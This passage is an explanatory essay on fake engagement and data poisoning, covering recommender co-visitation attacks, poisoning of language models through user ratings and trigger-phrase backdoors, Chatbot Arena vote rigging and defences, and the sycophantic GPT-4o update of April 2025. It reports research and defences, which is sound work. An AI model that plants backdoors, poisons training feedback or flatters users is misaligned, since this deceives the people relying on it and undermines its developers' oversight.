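For *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the visitors, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these visitors among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so they could compare how popular the same songs became in each.

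In the first of two experiments, each visitor saw the songs in a random order, so only the download counts could influence them. In the second, the site sorted the songs by downloads, which also gave the popular ones the best positions.

In both experiments, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in every one of the eight worlds than among people who chose without seeing the counts. The worlds also disagreed about which songs those were. To measure this, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads across all 28 pairs of worlds:

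unpredictability of a song = average of |share in one world − share in the other|

If a song took 2% of downloads in one world and 6% in another, that pair of worlds would contribute 4 percentage points. Concentration and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment. The sorted list may not explain all of the increase, because the share of participants who were female also differed, from 36% in the first experiment to 74% in the second. The researchers doubt that this mattered much.

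The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. No one planted downloads in these experiments, so the differences between worlds came from the chance choices of real visitors. A few fake downloads at the start could presumably have had a similar effect. Salganik and colleagues guarded against this by letting each person add only one download to a song's displayed count and excluding anyone who said they had heard about the study from one of the bands.

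The published totals suggest that the counts mostly changed which songs people tried, and had less effect on whether they wanted a song once they had heard it. In the first experiment, visitors who saw the counts made 30.2 downloads per 100 listens, and those who didn't made 29.3. In the second, the figures were 40.1 and 38.8. These totals could hide opposite changes for popular and unpopular songs. The median visitor listened to just one song, so visitors often never heard the songs they didn't try first.

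In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested something closer to fake engagement. In a similar market with 12,207 participants, they reversed the true popularity ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. People also downloaded less overall, as one would expect if the ranking steered them towards worse songs.

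*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers an explanation for such recoveries. Even if many people pick whatever is popular, a substantial number may still pick what is best. Their choices make the better option look more popular, which persuades others to choose it, until it regains the lead.

Recovery is probably harder on a large platform. Every visitor to the music market could see all 48 songs on one menu, so even the song at the bottom could find listeners. A platform with millions of videos may rarely show the ones it ranks low. Recovery also takes time, and news videos soon go out of date.

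Warning people that bots made an option popular may not make them ignore its popularity. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025) had 1,997 people play an 11-round game against 20 bots, in which the less popular of two options paid more. They told half the participants that the other players were bots. This changed what participants believed about the other players, but the two groups' choices differed by only about 1%. The study was large enough to detect a difference of 10%, so a small effect remains possible.

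Verginer and colleagues also report that 30% of participants followed the majority even though it cost them money. That figure is weaker evidence. They classed people as herders if they chose an option more often after the majority had switched to it than before. Someone who chose by coin toss in five rounds before the switch and five after would meet that test 38% of the time. The game also differs greatly from choosing a song, since players had to work out which option paid better and didn't have to like either.

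### Purchased popularity in the field

Evidence about bought engagement is much weaker. The NATO StratCom purchases can't settle the question, because most of the posts came from invented profiles with almost no audience. Bought views are also harder to study than planted votes. Researchers know which votes they cast themselves, but if they order 1,000 views and the counter rises by 1,200, they can't easily tell whether the other 200 came from real viewers or from the seller delivering extra.

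Some marketing companies say that simulated popularity works. LatestLY's *Fake TikTok Fans and the History 'unethical' Pop Marketing* describes Chaotic Good Projects, an American company that runs social media accounts on thousands of iPhones to make a song look as if it is trending. According to the article, the artists' own posts then get more engagement. But the company sells this service, and the article doesn't compare these artists with similar ones who didn't use it. The company also advises posting heavily just after an artist appears on *Saturday Night Live*, when real interest would rise anyway.

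Press reports about music streaming often treat the effect on recommendations as established. McEvoy (2025), in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*, writes that every manipulated play count skews a service's recommendation algorithm, but gives no measurement. Veja claims in *Robôs criam sucessos fakes na música* that a song gains up to 21% more plays from real listeners when it gets onto Spotify's playlist of the day's hits.

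Veja cites no study for the 21% figure. The next person it quotes is George Knox, a researcher at Tilburg University, but he is talking about how fraud adds noise to recommendations, so the figure may not be his. It is also the maximum effect of being on the playlist, and fake plays would first have to get the song there. If they raised its chance of being added by 10 percentage points, the expected gain in real plays would be at most 2.1%.

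There is better evidence that prominence in general attracts an audience. Pachali and Datta, also at Tilburg, found that featuring a playlist prominently on Spotify attracts about twice as many followers as having major-label superstars on it, according to INFORMS's *New Research*. This doesn't show that fake plays bring exposure.

Fake accounts may also distort estimates of how much a playlist helps a song. Digimuziek's *Waarom Spotify-playlists luisteraars verliezen* (2026) reports that RapCaviar, one of Spotify's biggest playlists, lost 30% to 50% of its listeners, mainly because Spotify was removing fake accounts and AI spam. If so, any study that counted those accounts as real listeners would have exaggerated the value of a place on the playlist. The explanation is uncertain, though, because RapCaviar lost only 2.6% of its followers, so the fake accounts would have to have played the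 playlist but rarely followed it.

### Honest labels from a distorted sample

Suppose 1,000 fake views lead a recommender to show a video to 8,000 more people, and 200 of them watch. The platform then deletes the fake views, but the 200 real views stay.

Those 200 views are accurate labels, since each viewer chose to watch. Deleting the 1,000 fake views removes the false labels, but the log still contains more showings of this video, and to different people, than it would have without the fakes.

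Real views attracted by fake ones matter most to a system that ranks videos by number of views. Suppose 500 people would have watched a video without the fake views, and the fake views attracted another 200. Removing the fake views leaves a count of 700, which is still 40% too high.

Dividing views by showings is better, but it can still mislead if the extra showings went to a different audience. Suppose the platform has 100,000 users, of whom 20,000 are fans of the video's subject. The 500 original views came from fans, and the 200 extra views came from everyone else:

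| Group | Users | Shown the video | Chance of being shown it | Watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25% | 500 |
| Others | 80,000 | 8,000 | 10% | 200 |

The plain rate is 700 views in 13,000 showings, or 5.4%, which is too high because fans were more likely to be shown the video. Fans watched 10% of the time and others 2.5%. If everyone had been shown the video, 2,000 people from each group would have watched, so the true rate across all users is 4%.

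The platform can correct for this by dividing each view by the chance that the viewer had of being shown the video, a method called inverse propensity weighting:

500 ÷ 0.25 + 200 ÷ 0.10 = 2,000 + 2,000 = 4,000

That gives 4,000 views from 100,000 users, or 4%, which is correct. For this estimate, the platform needs only the chances it actually used, including any increase the fakes caused. To decide how many of the 700 public views, or how much of the creator's income, came from the fraud, it would have to work out who would have seen the video without the fakes, which is harder.

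To use this method, the platform must record every showing, including those that nobody acted on, and how likely each one was. Every group must also have had some chance of seeing the video. In this example, only fans saw it before the fake views, so no weighting could have revealed what others thought. The fake views accidentally gave the platform useful information by getting the video shown to people who weren't fans.

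Weighting also magnifies any fake views that the platform misses. If 20 fake views from accounts that look like ordinary non-fans remain in the log, each counts as 10, and together they add 200 to the estimate of 4,000. If those accounts had only a 1% chance of being shown the video, each view would count as 100. Engineers often cap the weights to limit such errors, but a cap undoes part of the correction.

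Dividing by the chance of exposure doesn't fully correct for fake votes if they changed how people reacted to the item as well as how many people saw it. In the news site experiment, Taylor and his colleagues found that the planted votes changed the proportion of up-votes that the same groups of users gave, so these real users' votes partly reflected the fake ones. A platform that displays popularity would also have to record the count each person saw, so that engineers could compare how similar people reacted to the same item at different counts.

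## Fake clicks in "people also viewed" recommendations

Fake accounts that open a popular item and then an obscure one may be able to get the obscure one onto the popular item's "people also viewed" list. Engineers call this item-to-item recommendation, because the list depends on the item being viewed and can be the same for every visitor.

A co-visit is a visit in which the same person opens both items, usually in one browser session. If sites ranked by co-visits alone, the most popular items would appear on every list, so they adjust for popularity. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, give the general formula as

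similarity of A and B = co-visits of A and B ÷ f(visits to A, visits to B)

In the method Amazon published, f is the square root of the product of the two visit counts. YouTube's method, published in 2010, uses the product without the square root.

Suppose a popular video has 10,000 views and the site uses the square root. Its page recommends three others. A script then runs 40 sessions that each open both the popular video and an obscure one with 20 views.

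| Video | Views | Co-visits with the popular video | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First on the list | 4,000 | 400 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Second | 2,500 | 250 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Third | 900 | 120 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Obscure video | 20, then 60 | 0, then 40 | 0 | 0.052 |

The obscure video goes straight to second place. The popular video's own count rises by only 0.4%, so nobody watching that number would notice.

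Without the square root, the attack needs even fewer fake sessions. The popular video's views are the same in every comparison on its page, so the formula ranks other videos by the share of their own views that were co-visits. The three listed videos score 10%, 10% and 13.3%. After four fake sessions, the obscure video scores 4 out of 24, or 16.7%, and takes first place.

YouTube's method excluded videos with too few views, which makes recommendations much harder to manipulate with fake clicks. If the minimum were 500, the obscure video would need 480 more views before it could appear, and about 67 of them would have to be co-visits for it to rank first.

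### Why obscure items are cheapest to link

Suppose an item has t views, none of them shared with the page it is trying to get onto, and the lowest item on that page's list has a share r of co-visits. Under the formula without the square root, the number of fake sessions m has to satisfy

m > r × t ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 10%, an item with 20 views needs 3 fake sessions and an item with 20,000 views needs 2,223. The well-known item needs more because the fake sessions have to offset its real views, which are evidence that most of its audience has no interest in the other item.

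The number of sessions needed also depends on the competing videos on the page. With the square root, it takes 28 sessions to overtake the third video in the table. It takes only three on the page of a little-known video whose lowest listed neighbour has 30 views and 3 co-visits.

Links between two obscure items take the fewest fake clicks to create, though few people will see them. They are also hard to detect, because a couple of real visitors with odd combinations of interests can produce the same click counts. In *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, Feng, Yang and colleagues list these accidental pairings among the main difficulties in detecting attacks that use very few fake clicks.

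An attacker who wants an audience has to weigh the number of fake sessions each page requires against the traffic it gets. Yang and colleagues' attacker looks for the set of pages with the most visits that a fixed number of fake sessions can reach. In their simulated site of 100,000 items, this worked better than targeting the most popular pages first.

### Tests on five real sites

How well an attacker can plan depends on what the site reveals. Yang and colleagues assumed three levels of knowledge. An insider might know every co-visit count and the minimum number of views. On YouTube, an outsider could see the recommendation lists and the view counts. On eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, an outsider could see only the lists and had to guess popularity from clues such as the number of reviews.

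In the simulation, the insider succeeded on every page chosen. The attacker who saw only the lists still gained almost a third as much exposure as the insider, where exposure is the share of all visits to the site that land on a page listing the promoted item. Even the insider gained no more than about 0.3% of visits, but that could be a large audience for an unknown item.

The researchers then tried the attack on the real sites for three weeks, after about a week of preparation. On each site they chose 20 items to promote and 20 to push off other items' lists. They counted a promotion as successful on a page if the item entered the visible part of that page's list, which meant the top nine on YouTube, five on eBay, four on Amazon and three on Yelp.

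On YouTube, the fake visits worked on more than half of the chosen pages. On average, each promoted video appeared on the pages of more than 200 others, and those pages had over 600,000 views in total. The changes took one or two days to appear. Pushing a video off a list took more fake visits than adding one, because several other videos had to overtake it.

The number of fake co-visits needed per page is uncertain. Yang and colleagues limited themselves to about 2,400 every 12 hours, or roughly 100,000 over the three weeks. If that limit covered all 40 videos together, each successful promotion took at most 25 fake co-visits on average. If each video had its own limit, the figure could be as high as 500. They don't say which, but their chart of fake co-visits per page runs up to 1,000, which fits separate limits better.

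The attack worked less well on the other sites. Promoted restaurants on Yelp reached a little over 20 lists on average, and people on LinkedIn gained about 15. eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users than to anonymous ones. Amazon replaced a product's "also viewed" list with one based on purchases once the product had sold about five times in some period. The researchers didn't attack purchase-based lists because they would have had to buy the products.

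These results measure places on recommendation lists, not how many people clicked. The researchers also chose pages on subjects similar to those of the promoted items and apparently had no untouched items for comparison, so a few of the successes might have happened anyway, though it is unlikely that 200 per video did.

Public view counts made the attack easier to plan. When the simulated site showed only a range, such as 2,000 to 4,000 views, the attacker who relied on public counts gained about 40% less exposure. This defence has little downside because visitors can still see roughly how popular a video is, but it does not protect against an insider.

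### Riding on popular products at Taobao

Sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, have used the same trick, which Li, Li and colleagues (2021) call the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*. Groups of accounts click on popular products and on one low-quality product, so that the recommender shows the low-quality product to people who like the popular ones. The researchers studied what these clicks had in common and built a detection system, RICD, which they report found large-scale fake clicks quickly and effectively in real shopping data.

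Like the system Google used at YouTube, RICD looks for groups of accounts that act in lockstep, in this case by nearly all clicking on the same products. For example, 30 accounts might all have clicked on the same four popular phones and the same unknown charger.

In *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared RICD with their own system, GFDN. Their Taobao data had about 3.1 million links between 996,090 customers and 381,611 products. Of these links, 0.62% were labelled fraudulent and 3.53% legitimate, mostly by human experts, and the rest were unlabelled. A second dataset, from a public competition to detect this attack, had 1.05 million links. The table shows the results on labelled links, in percent. The middle row gives results for a simple rule that flags links only where both the customer and the product have enough other links.

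| Method | Fakes found, Taobao | Flagged links that were fake, Taobao | Fakes found, competition | Flagged links that were fake, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RICD | 100.0 | 48.3 | 61.7 | 39.1 |
| Minimum number of links | 77.7 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 50.9 |
| GFDN | 98.1 | 92.5 | 87.5 | 61.5 |

RICD's perfect score on Taobao is misleading. It did best there when Yu and colleagues set the smallest group to one customer and two products. At that setting, RICD flags everyone who clicked on at least two products instead of looking for groups. It could hardly miss a fake, because Yu and colleagues had labelled the links of customers with only one link as normal. The setting would be useless for cleaning a "people also viewed" list, because only customers who clicked on at least two products create co-visits, and removing them all would leave none.

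GFDN did better because it also uses information such as the number of purchases, and it learns from the experts' labels. But its 92.5% depends on how common fakes are, and they made up about 15% of the labelled links on Taobao. If they made up 1% of all links and the error rates stayed the same, only about 42% of the links GFDN flagged would be fake. It would still discard only 1.4% of genuine links, which is acceptable for cleaning a training log, but its flags would be too unreliable to justify closing accounts.

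### Models with hidden features

Many recommenders give every user and every item a short list of numbers, called hidden features, instead of comparing co-visit counts directly. They estimate a user's interest in an item by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If a camping fan has the features (0.9, 0.1) and a tent video has (0.8, 0.2), the score is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A gambling advert with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18. Training sets the features automatically, adjusting them until the scores fit the clicks in the log.

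Poisoning means adding false data to change what a model learns. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) describes the usual form, in which an attacker adds fake users as extra rows in a table of users and items. The table has a 1 where a user clicked on an item or took another positive action, and a 0 where nothing is known.

Suppose the fake users click on camping videos and the gambling advert. Training fits the camping clicks by giving these users features close to those of real camping fans. It fits the advert clicks by moving the advert's features closer to the fake users' features, perhaps to (0.5, 0.6). The real fan's score for the advert then rises from 0.18 to 0.51, although the fan's history hasn't changed. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020) reports this movement in trained models and describes the fake users as pulling the promoted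 item towards normal users.

Early attacks used simple rules to choose what the fake users clicked on. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) contrasts these with newer attacks that researchers optimise for one type of recommender. Optimised attacks can require the attacker to know a lot about the system. *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) explains that "white-box" attacks assume access to the model's structure, its parameters and every user's interactions. Few people outside a platform have all of that, so white-box results are best read as an upper limit on what an outside attacker could achieve.

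An outsider can instead train a substitute model on public data, design fake users that change its recommendations, and hope that they have the same effect on the real model. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* aims to make attacks transfer more reliably between models. *IndirectAD* (2025), which promotes an item by tying it to a second "trigger" item, assumes that the attacker has at least some data from the same kind of service, and acknowledges that the attack may work less well with data from elsewhere. It also warns against treating its results on public datasets as direct evidence about commercial platforms, where an attacker would have to pay for accounts and get past several kinds of fraud detection.

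In a survey of the field, *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers lack a comprehensive understanding of what attackers can do and have not systematically matched defences to types of attack. The laboratory studies are good evidence that fake users can shift hidden features, but weak evidence of how many fake users this would take on a large platform. The test on five real sites is more direct evidence, but it is old and involved simpler systems. Google had already described a deep-learning recommender for YouTube by then, and Yang and colleagues, who ran the test, say it was unclear whether their attack would work on it.

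*IndirectAD* suggests that platforms watch for sudden changes in how often two items occur together, especially when one is unpopular. In the first example, suppose the site has 100,000 visitors and nobody views the same video twice. By chance, the popular and obscure videos would have about 6 visitors in common, but they have 40, nearly seven times as many. The third video on the list has only 1.3 times as many as expected by chance. The platform would still need to look at the accounts, as with the jump in plays of "Earrings", because the maker of the popular video may have recommended the obscure one.

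### Removing the clicks that fit worst

Engineers often clean a log by dropping the clicks that a model finds hardest to fit. They measure this by the loss, which for a click is

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the click)

The loss is close to 0 when the model gave a click a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Suppose a model groups users with similar histories and predicts each group's actual click rate. If one person in a group of 1,000 opens a video by accident, the model gives that click a probability of 0.1%, so its loss is 6.9. In another group of 1,000, 100 people open a video they like. Each of those clicks has a probability of 10% and a loss of 2.3. A rule that drops every click with a loss above 3 removes the accidental click and keeps the 100 real ones.

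Dropping high-loss clicks filters out accidental ones because a slip of the thumb has little to do with the person's history or with anyone else's slip, so the model can't learn to predict it. Coordinated fake clicks repeat one pattern, which the model does learn. If 50 fake accounts share the same history and 45 of them click on the promoted video, the model gives each of those clicks a probability of 90% and a loss of about 0.1. A stricter rule would delete the real fans' clicks, which have higher losses, long before it deleted the fake ones.

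Fakes that imitate real users can be worse still:

| 1,000 real users, of whom 20 click | Click rate | Loss per click | Clicks kept by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fake accounts | 2% | 3.9 | 0 of 20 |
| 50 fake accounts with the same history, all of which click | 6.7% | 2.7 | 70 of 70 |

The rule deletes all 20 real clicks when there are no fakes, but keeps every click, real and fake, when the fakes are added, because they make this kind of click common enough to expect. It therefore penalises an honest video for having a small audience and fails to catch a promoted one.

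These examples are simplified, and a real model might not fit the fake clicks so easily. If the fake accounts are few and have varied histories, their clicks may look like accidents and the rule may catch them. The indirect evidence is mixed. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks* found that fake users can form clusters in the hidden features, which suggests that a model could learn their shared pattern. But for one of the attacks it tested, the fake users' clicks were distributed almost like normal users' clicks.

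A platform can also check whether a click rate depends too heavily on one small group of accounts. In the table, removing the 50 fake accounts cuts the click rate from 6.7% to 2%, while removing 50 typical real users would hardly change it. The platform doesn't need to know which accounts are fake, because it could leave out each batch of recently created accounts in turn. But it would have to retrain or approximate the model each time. A large drop doesn't prove fraud, because a new video's first real fans may also have joined recently.

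## Fabricated votes and ratings on language models

Chatbot users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some sites ask visitors to choose the better of two replies. Developers use both ratings and comparisons to train language models, and leaderboards use the comparisons to rank models. Both are explicit feedback, but people can still submit ratings or votes that don't reflect their real opinions.

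### From a rating to a trained model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model replies to prompts, OpenAI scores the replies with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One of these signals can come from users' ratings.

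To turn votes between two replies into a reward signal, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score. They usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded votes.

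Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It compares each reply's current probability with its probability before this training began:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(new ÷ old probability of the preferred reply) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the rejected reply)])

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss for a pair of replies starts at 0.693. If β is 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred reply and halving that of the other lowers the loss to 0.626, so training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. A related method, KTO, uses single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings instead of pairs. Neither method checks whether the preferred reply is true.

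### Teaching a model a false claim

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could teach a model something false. Their attacker could write prompts and rate the replies, but couldn't write the replies or access the training data.

The attacker has to get the model to produce the false claim before rating it up. To do this, the attacker gets the model to choose more or less at random between a true and a false answer, and gives a thumbs-up only to the false one. A prompt that always produced the false answer would teach the model little, because a reply that is already almost certain can't become much more likely. In trials, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and two smaller models gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

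Hillel and colleagues ran their main training tests on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In the standard set-up, they trained it on 2,000 rated replies, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset.

They first gave the attacker direct access to the training data, to find the most false information this kind of training could instil. They then limited the attacker to prompts and ratings. The table shows how often, in percent, the trained model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

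| Attacker's access and goal | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the data, false claim | 97 | 93 |
| Ratings only, an invented animal is real | 51 or 65 (5 before) | little effect |
| Ratings only, false financial news | 80.7 (34 before) | little effect |
| Ratings only, insecure code | 53 | 60 |
| Ratings only, invented animal, trained with DPO | 11 | 5 |

The higher figure for the invented animal came from prompts that also contained the question the model would later face.

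The multiple-choice results are less alarming than they look, because each question about the animal had two options and a model choosing at random would pick the false one half the time. When the model picked the false option 51% of the time, the ratings had removed its preference for the truth without making it favour the false claim. Even 65% is well below the 97% achieved with direct access.

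On open questions about the animal or the news, the model's answers mostly reflected what it had learned earlier, even when 40% of the data was poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, it gave the false answer 16% of the time when half the ratings were poisoned, but few attackers could supply half of a company's feedback.

Insecure code was the exception. In 60% of open-ended coding tasks, the model wrote programs that did not verify the identity of the website they contacted, which could let someone intercept the data. The model could already write such code before the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour output it can already produce than output that contradicts what it has learned.

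They also describe the effects under DPO as comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below 51%. Their wording doesn't make clear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase.

The poisoning barely changed the models' scores on a short test of general knowledge, so a company that checked only such scores would miss it. But the experiments used small models and simulated feedback, and there is no evidence that anyone has changed a deployed product in this way. Companies may also filter ratings before using them, and hundreds of prompts that ask a model to choose at random between the same two statements should be fairly easy to spot.

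Language model companies may also have more time for such checks than a video platform does. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it a year earlier, whereas the YouTube model that Liu and colleagues describe trains on new data every day.

### Whether honest users dilute an attacker

Sixty fake clicks hardly change the click rate of an item shown a million times. A popular chatbot has millions of users, so one might likewise expect their honest ratings to outweigh a few hundred fake ones.

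To test whether ordinary ratings would dilute the attack, Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples of false financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model still chose the false news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34% before the attack. They suggest that the ordinary ratings did little to counteract the poisoned ones because they changed the model in unrelated ways, as a recipe rating, for example, gives the model no reason to doubt a false claim about the stock market.

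Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested dilution on a much larger scale. They worked mainly on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text without any ratings. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. In each training set they hid 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

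The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so more than 20 times as much clean text gave no protection. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example replies. They taught models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

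Neither experiment used ratings. The attacker chose the exact text that the model learned from, which a chatbot user can't do. In some tests, training on more clean text afterwards gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not check whether a hidden behaviour planted in pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a model into a commercial chatbot.

The results make sense if honest data dilutes fake data only when both are about the same thing. A secret trigger phrase never appears in clean text, so training on clean text does not directly counter the model's response to the phrase. Likewise, no honest user asks about an invented animal. Many people do ask about well-known companies and share prices, and their ratings of correct answers should counteract a false claim. Hillel and colleagues used general feedback as their ordinary data, so their test shows little about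 how well such ratings would work.

Dilution should therefore protect popular subjects better than obscure ones, much as fake views do less to promote an item that already has many real ones. A company can't rely on its total number of users to protect every subject.

### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

Votes on a leaderboard all concern the same few models, so honest votes should dilute fake ones more effectively there. Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It ranks models by Bradley-Terry scores, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a vote. A model with a 10-point lead should win only 51.4% of the time.

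Hiding models' names is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite company, but models can be recognised by their replies. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers trained simple programs to identify a model from the words it used. With well-chosen prompts, the programs correctly judged whether a reply came from a given model more than 95% of the time.

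The researchers then used past voting data to simulate an attacker, without casting any votes on the real site. The attacker voted only after recognising the target model, so it had to request many comparisons for each vote.

| Model | Change in rank | Fake votes | Comparisons requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 5th | 163 | 10,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
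| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental version) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The number of comparisons is the better guide to how hard the attack would be, because a site can limit how many each visitor requests. If each account could request 50 a day, 90 accounts would need ten days to request 45,000.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker who can recognise all the models can raise a target model's score using almost any comparison, including the roughly 99% that don't involve the target. This works because a Bradley-Terry score, like a chess rating, depends on the strength of a model's opponents. If the target has often beaten model D, a fake vote for D against some third model raises D's score, and the target's score rises too because its past wins over D now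 count for more.

A simulation of fake voting used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. When the attacker could identify every model, 20,000 fake votes raised the target models by about ten places in the ranking on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only on the target. Targets rose about five places even when they never appeared in a comparison.

Min and colleagues write that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, but these tests used 20,000, or more than 1% of all votes. The target models also started at about 92nd place on average, where moving up ten places may be easier than reaching the top.

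Adding 100,000 honest new votes reduced the attacker's effect on the ranking by only about one place. The simulation already included about 1.5 million honest votes, so the new ones increased the total by less than 7%, too little to show whether honest votes dilute fake ones.

### First place by two votes

A leaderboard can also be fragile without an attacker. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. In one set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough.

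The two leading models were versions of GPT-4. The second-placed one had lost a comparison to the model ranked 43rd and another to the model ranked 45th, and it moved into first place when the researchers removed those losses. (At one point they describe it as having been first already, but that doesn't fit the rest of their account.)

Upsets like these affect a Bradley-Terry score much more than expected results do. When the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a win raises its score in proportion to 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, while a loss lowers it in proportion to 0.95. Removing one such loss therefore raises the score about as much as adding 19 wins over the same opponent.

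Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other sets of votes and on sports results:

| Data | Results removed to change first place | Total results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena (images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
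| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench was much more stable than the arenas. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because experts judged replies to 80 carefully designed questions, while the arenas rely on visitors' own prompts and votes. MT-bench also compared only six models, so wider gaps between them could partly explain its stability.

The researchers found the two votes that could change Chatbot Arena's leader by searching for the most influential ones, so another pair might not have the same effect. The result mainly shows that two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied. Ranking them as equal would have been more accurate than naming a winner, and would have given an attacker less to gain from a few votes. Chatbot Arena also publishes rankings that allow for statistical uncertainty, but Huang and colleagues found that removing a small share of votes could change which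 model held sole first place in some of those too.

### Defences for leaderboards

When the first of the two rigging studies appeared in January 2025, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, activity limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and it discarded votes if a reply revealed a model's name. After working with the researchers, it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. The researchers concluded that these measures substantially increased the cost of an attack. Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard, though a successful attempt might have gone unnoticed.

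*Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) warns that logins, limits and CAPTCHAs are still imperfect. It found that people can also recognise the models on image leaderboards by comparing an anonymous picture with pictures they have generated. With 22 models, this method identified the right one about 85% of the time and cost about $5.40 per picture. A thousand pictures would cost about $5,400, which is little for a company that wants to promote its own model.

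Min and colleagues tested several ways to detect rigging. Suspending users who repeatedly cast the same kind of vote removed about 80% of the gain from one simple attack. A statistical test of whether a user's votes looked normal caught some other attacks, but attackers who mixed in ordinary votes mostly escaped it. An attacker can also spread votes over many accounts so no single one looks suspicious.

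They therefore also tried a filter that discards votes whose results are unlikely given the current scores, regardless of who cast them. The strictest version discarded any win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning. The most effective attack still raised its target model seven places.

This filter also discards honest votes. If model A beats model B 75% of the time, 100 honest votes should include about 25 for B. The filter would remove them all, so A would appear to win every time. It would also make it harder for an underrated model to rise in the rankings, because its unexpected wins would not count. Dropping the clicks that fit a recommender's model worst has a similar drawback.

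Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, describe three sources of unreliable votes: apathetic voters, who may click at random; adversarial voters, who want a particular model to win; and arbitrary voters, who rely on personal taste when a question has no right answer. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of the paper, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

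Random votes mostly shrink the gaps between models. If one model wins 60% of honest votes against another, making 10% of the votes random lowers this to 59%. The ranking usually stays the same unless the models were close. Someone who chooses which votes to falsify can do more damage with the same number of votes, whether on a leaderboard or in a fixed set of preference pairs.

### Misleading ratings from real users

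On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

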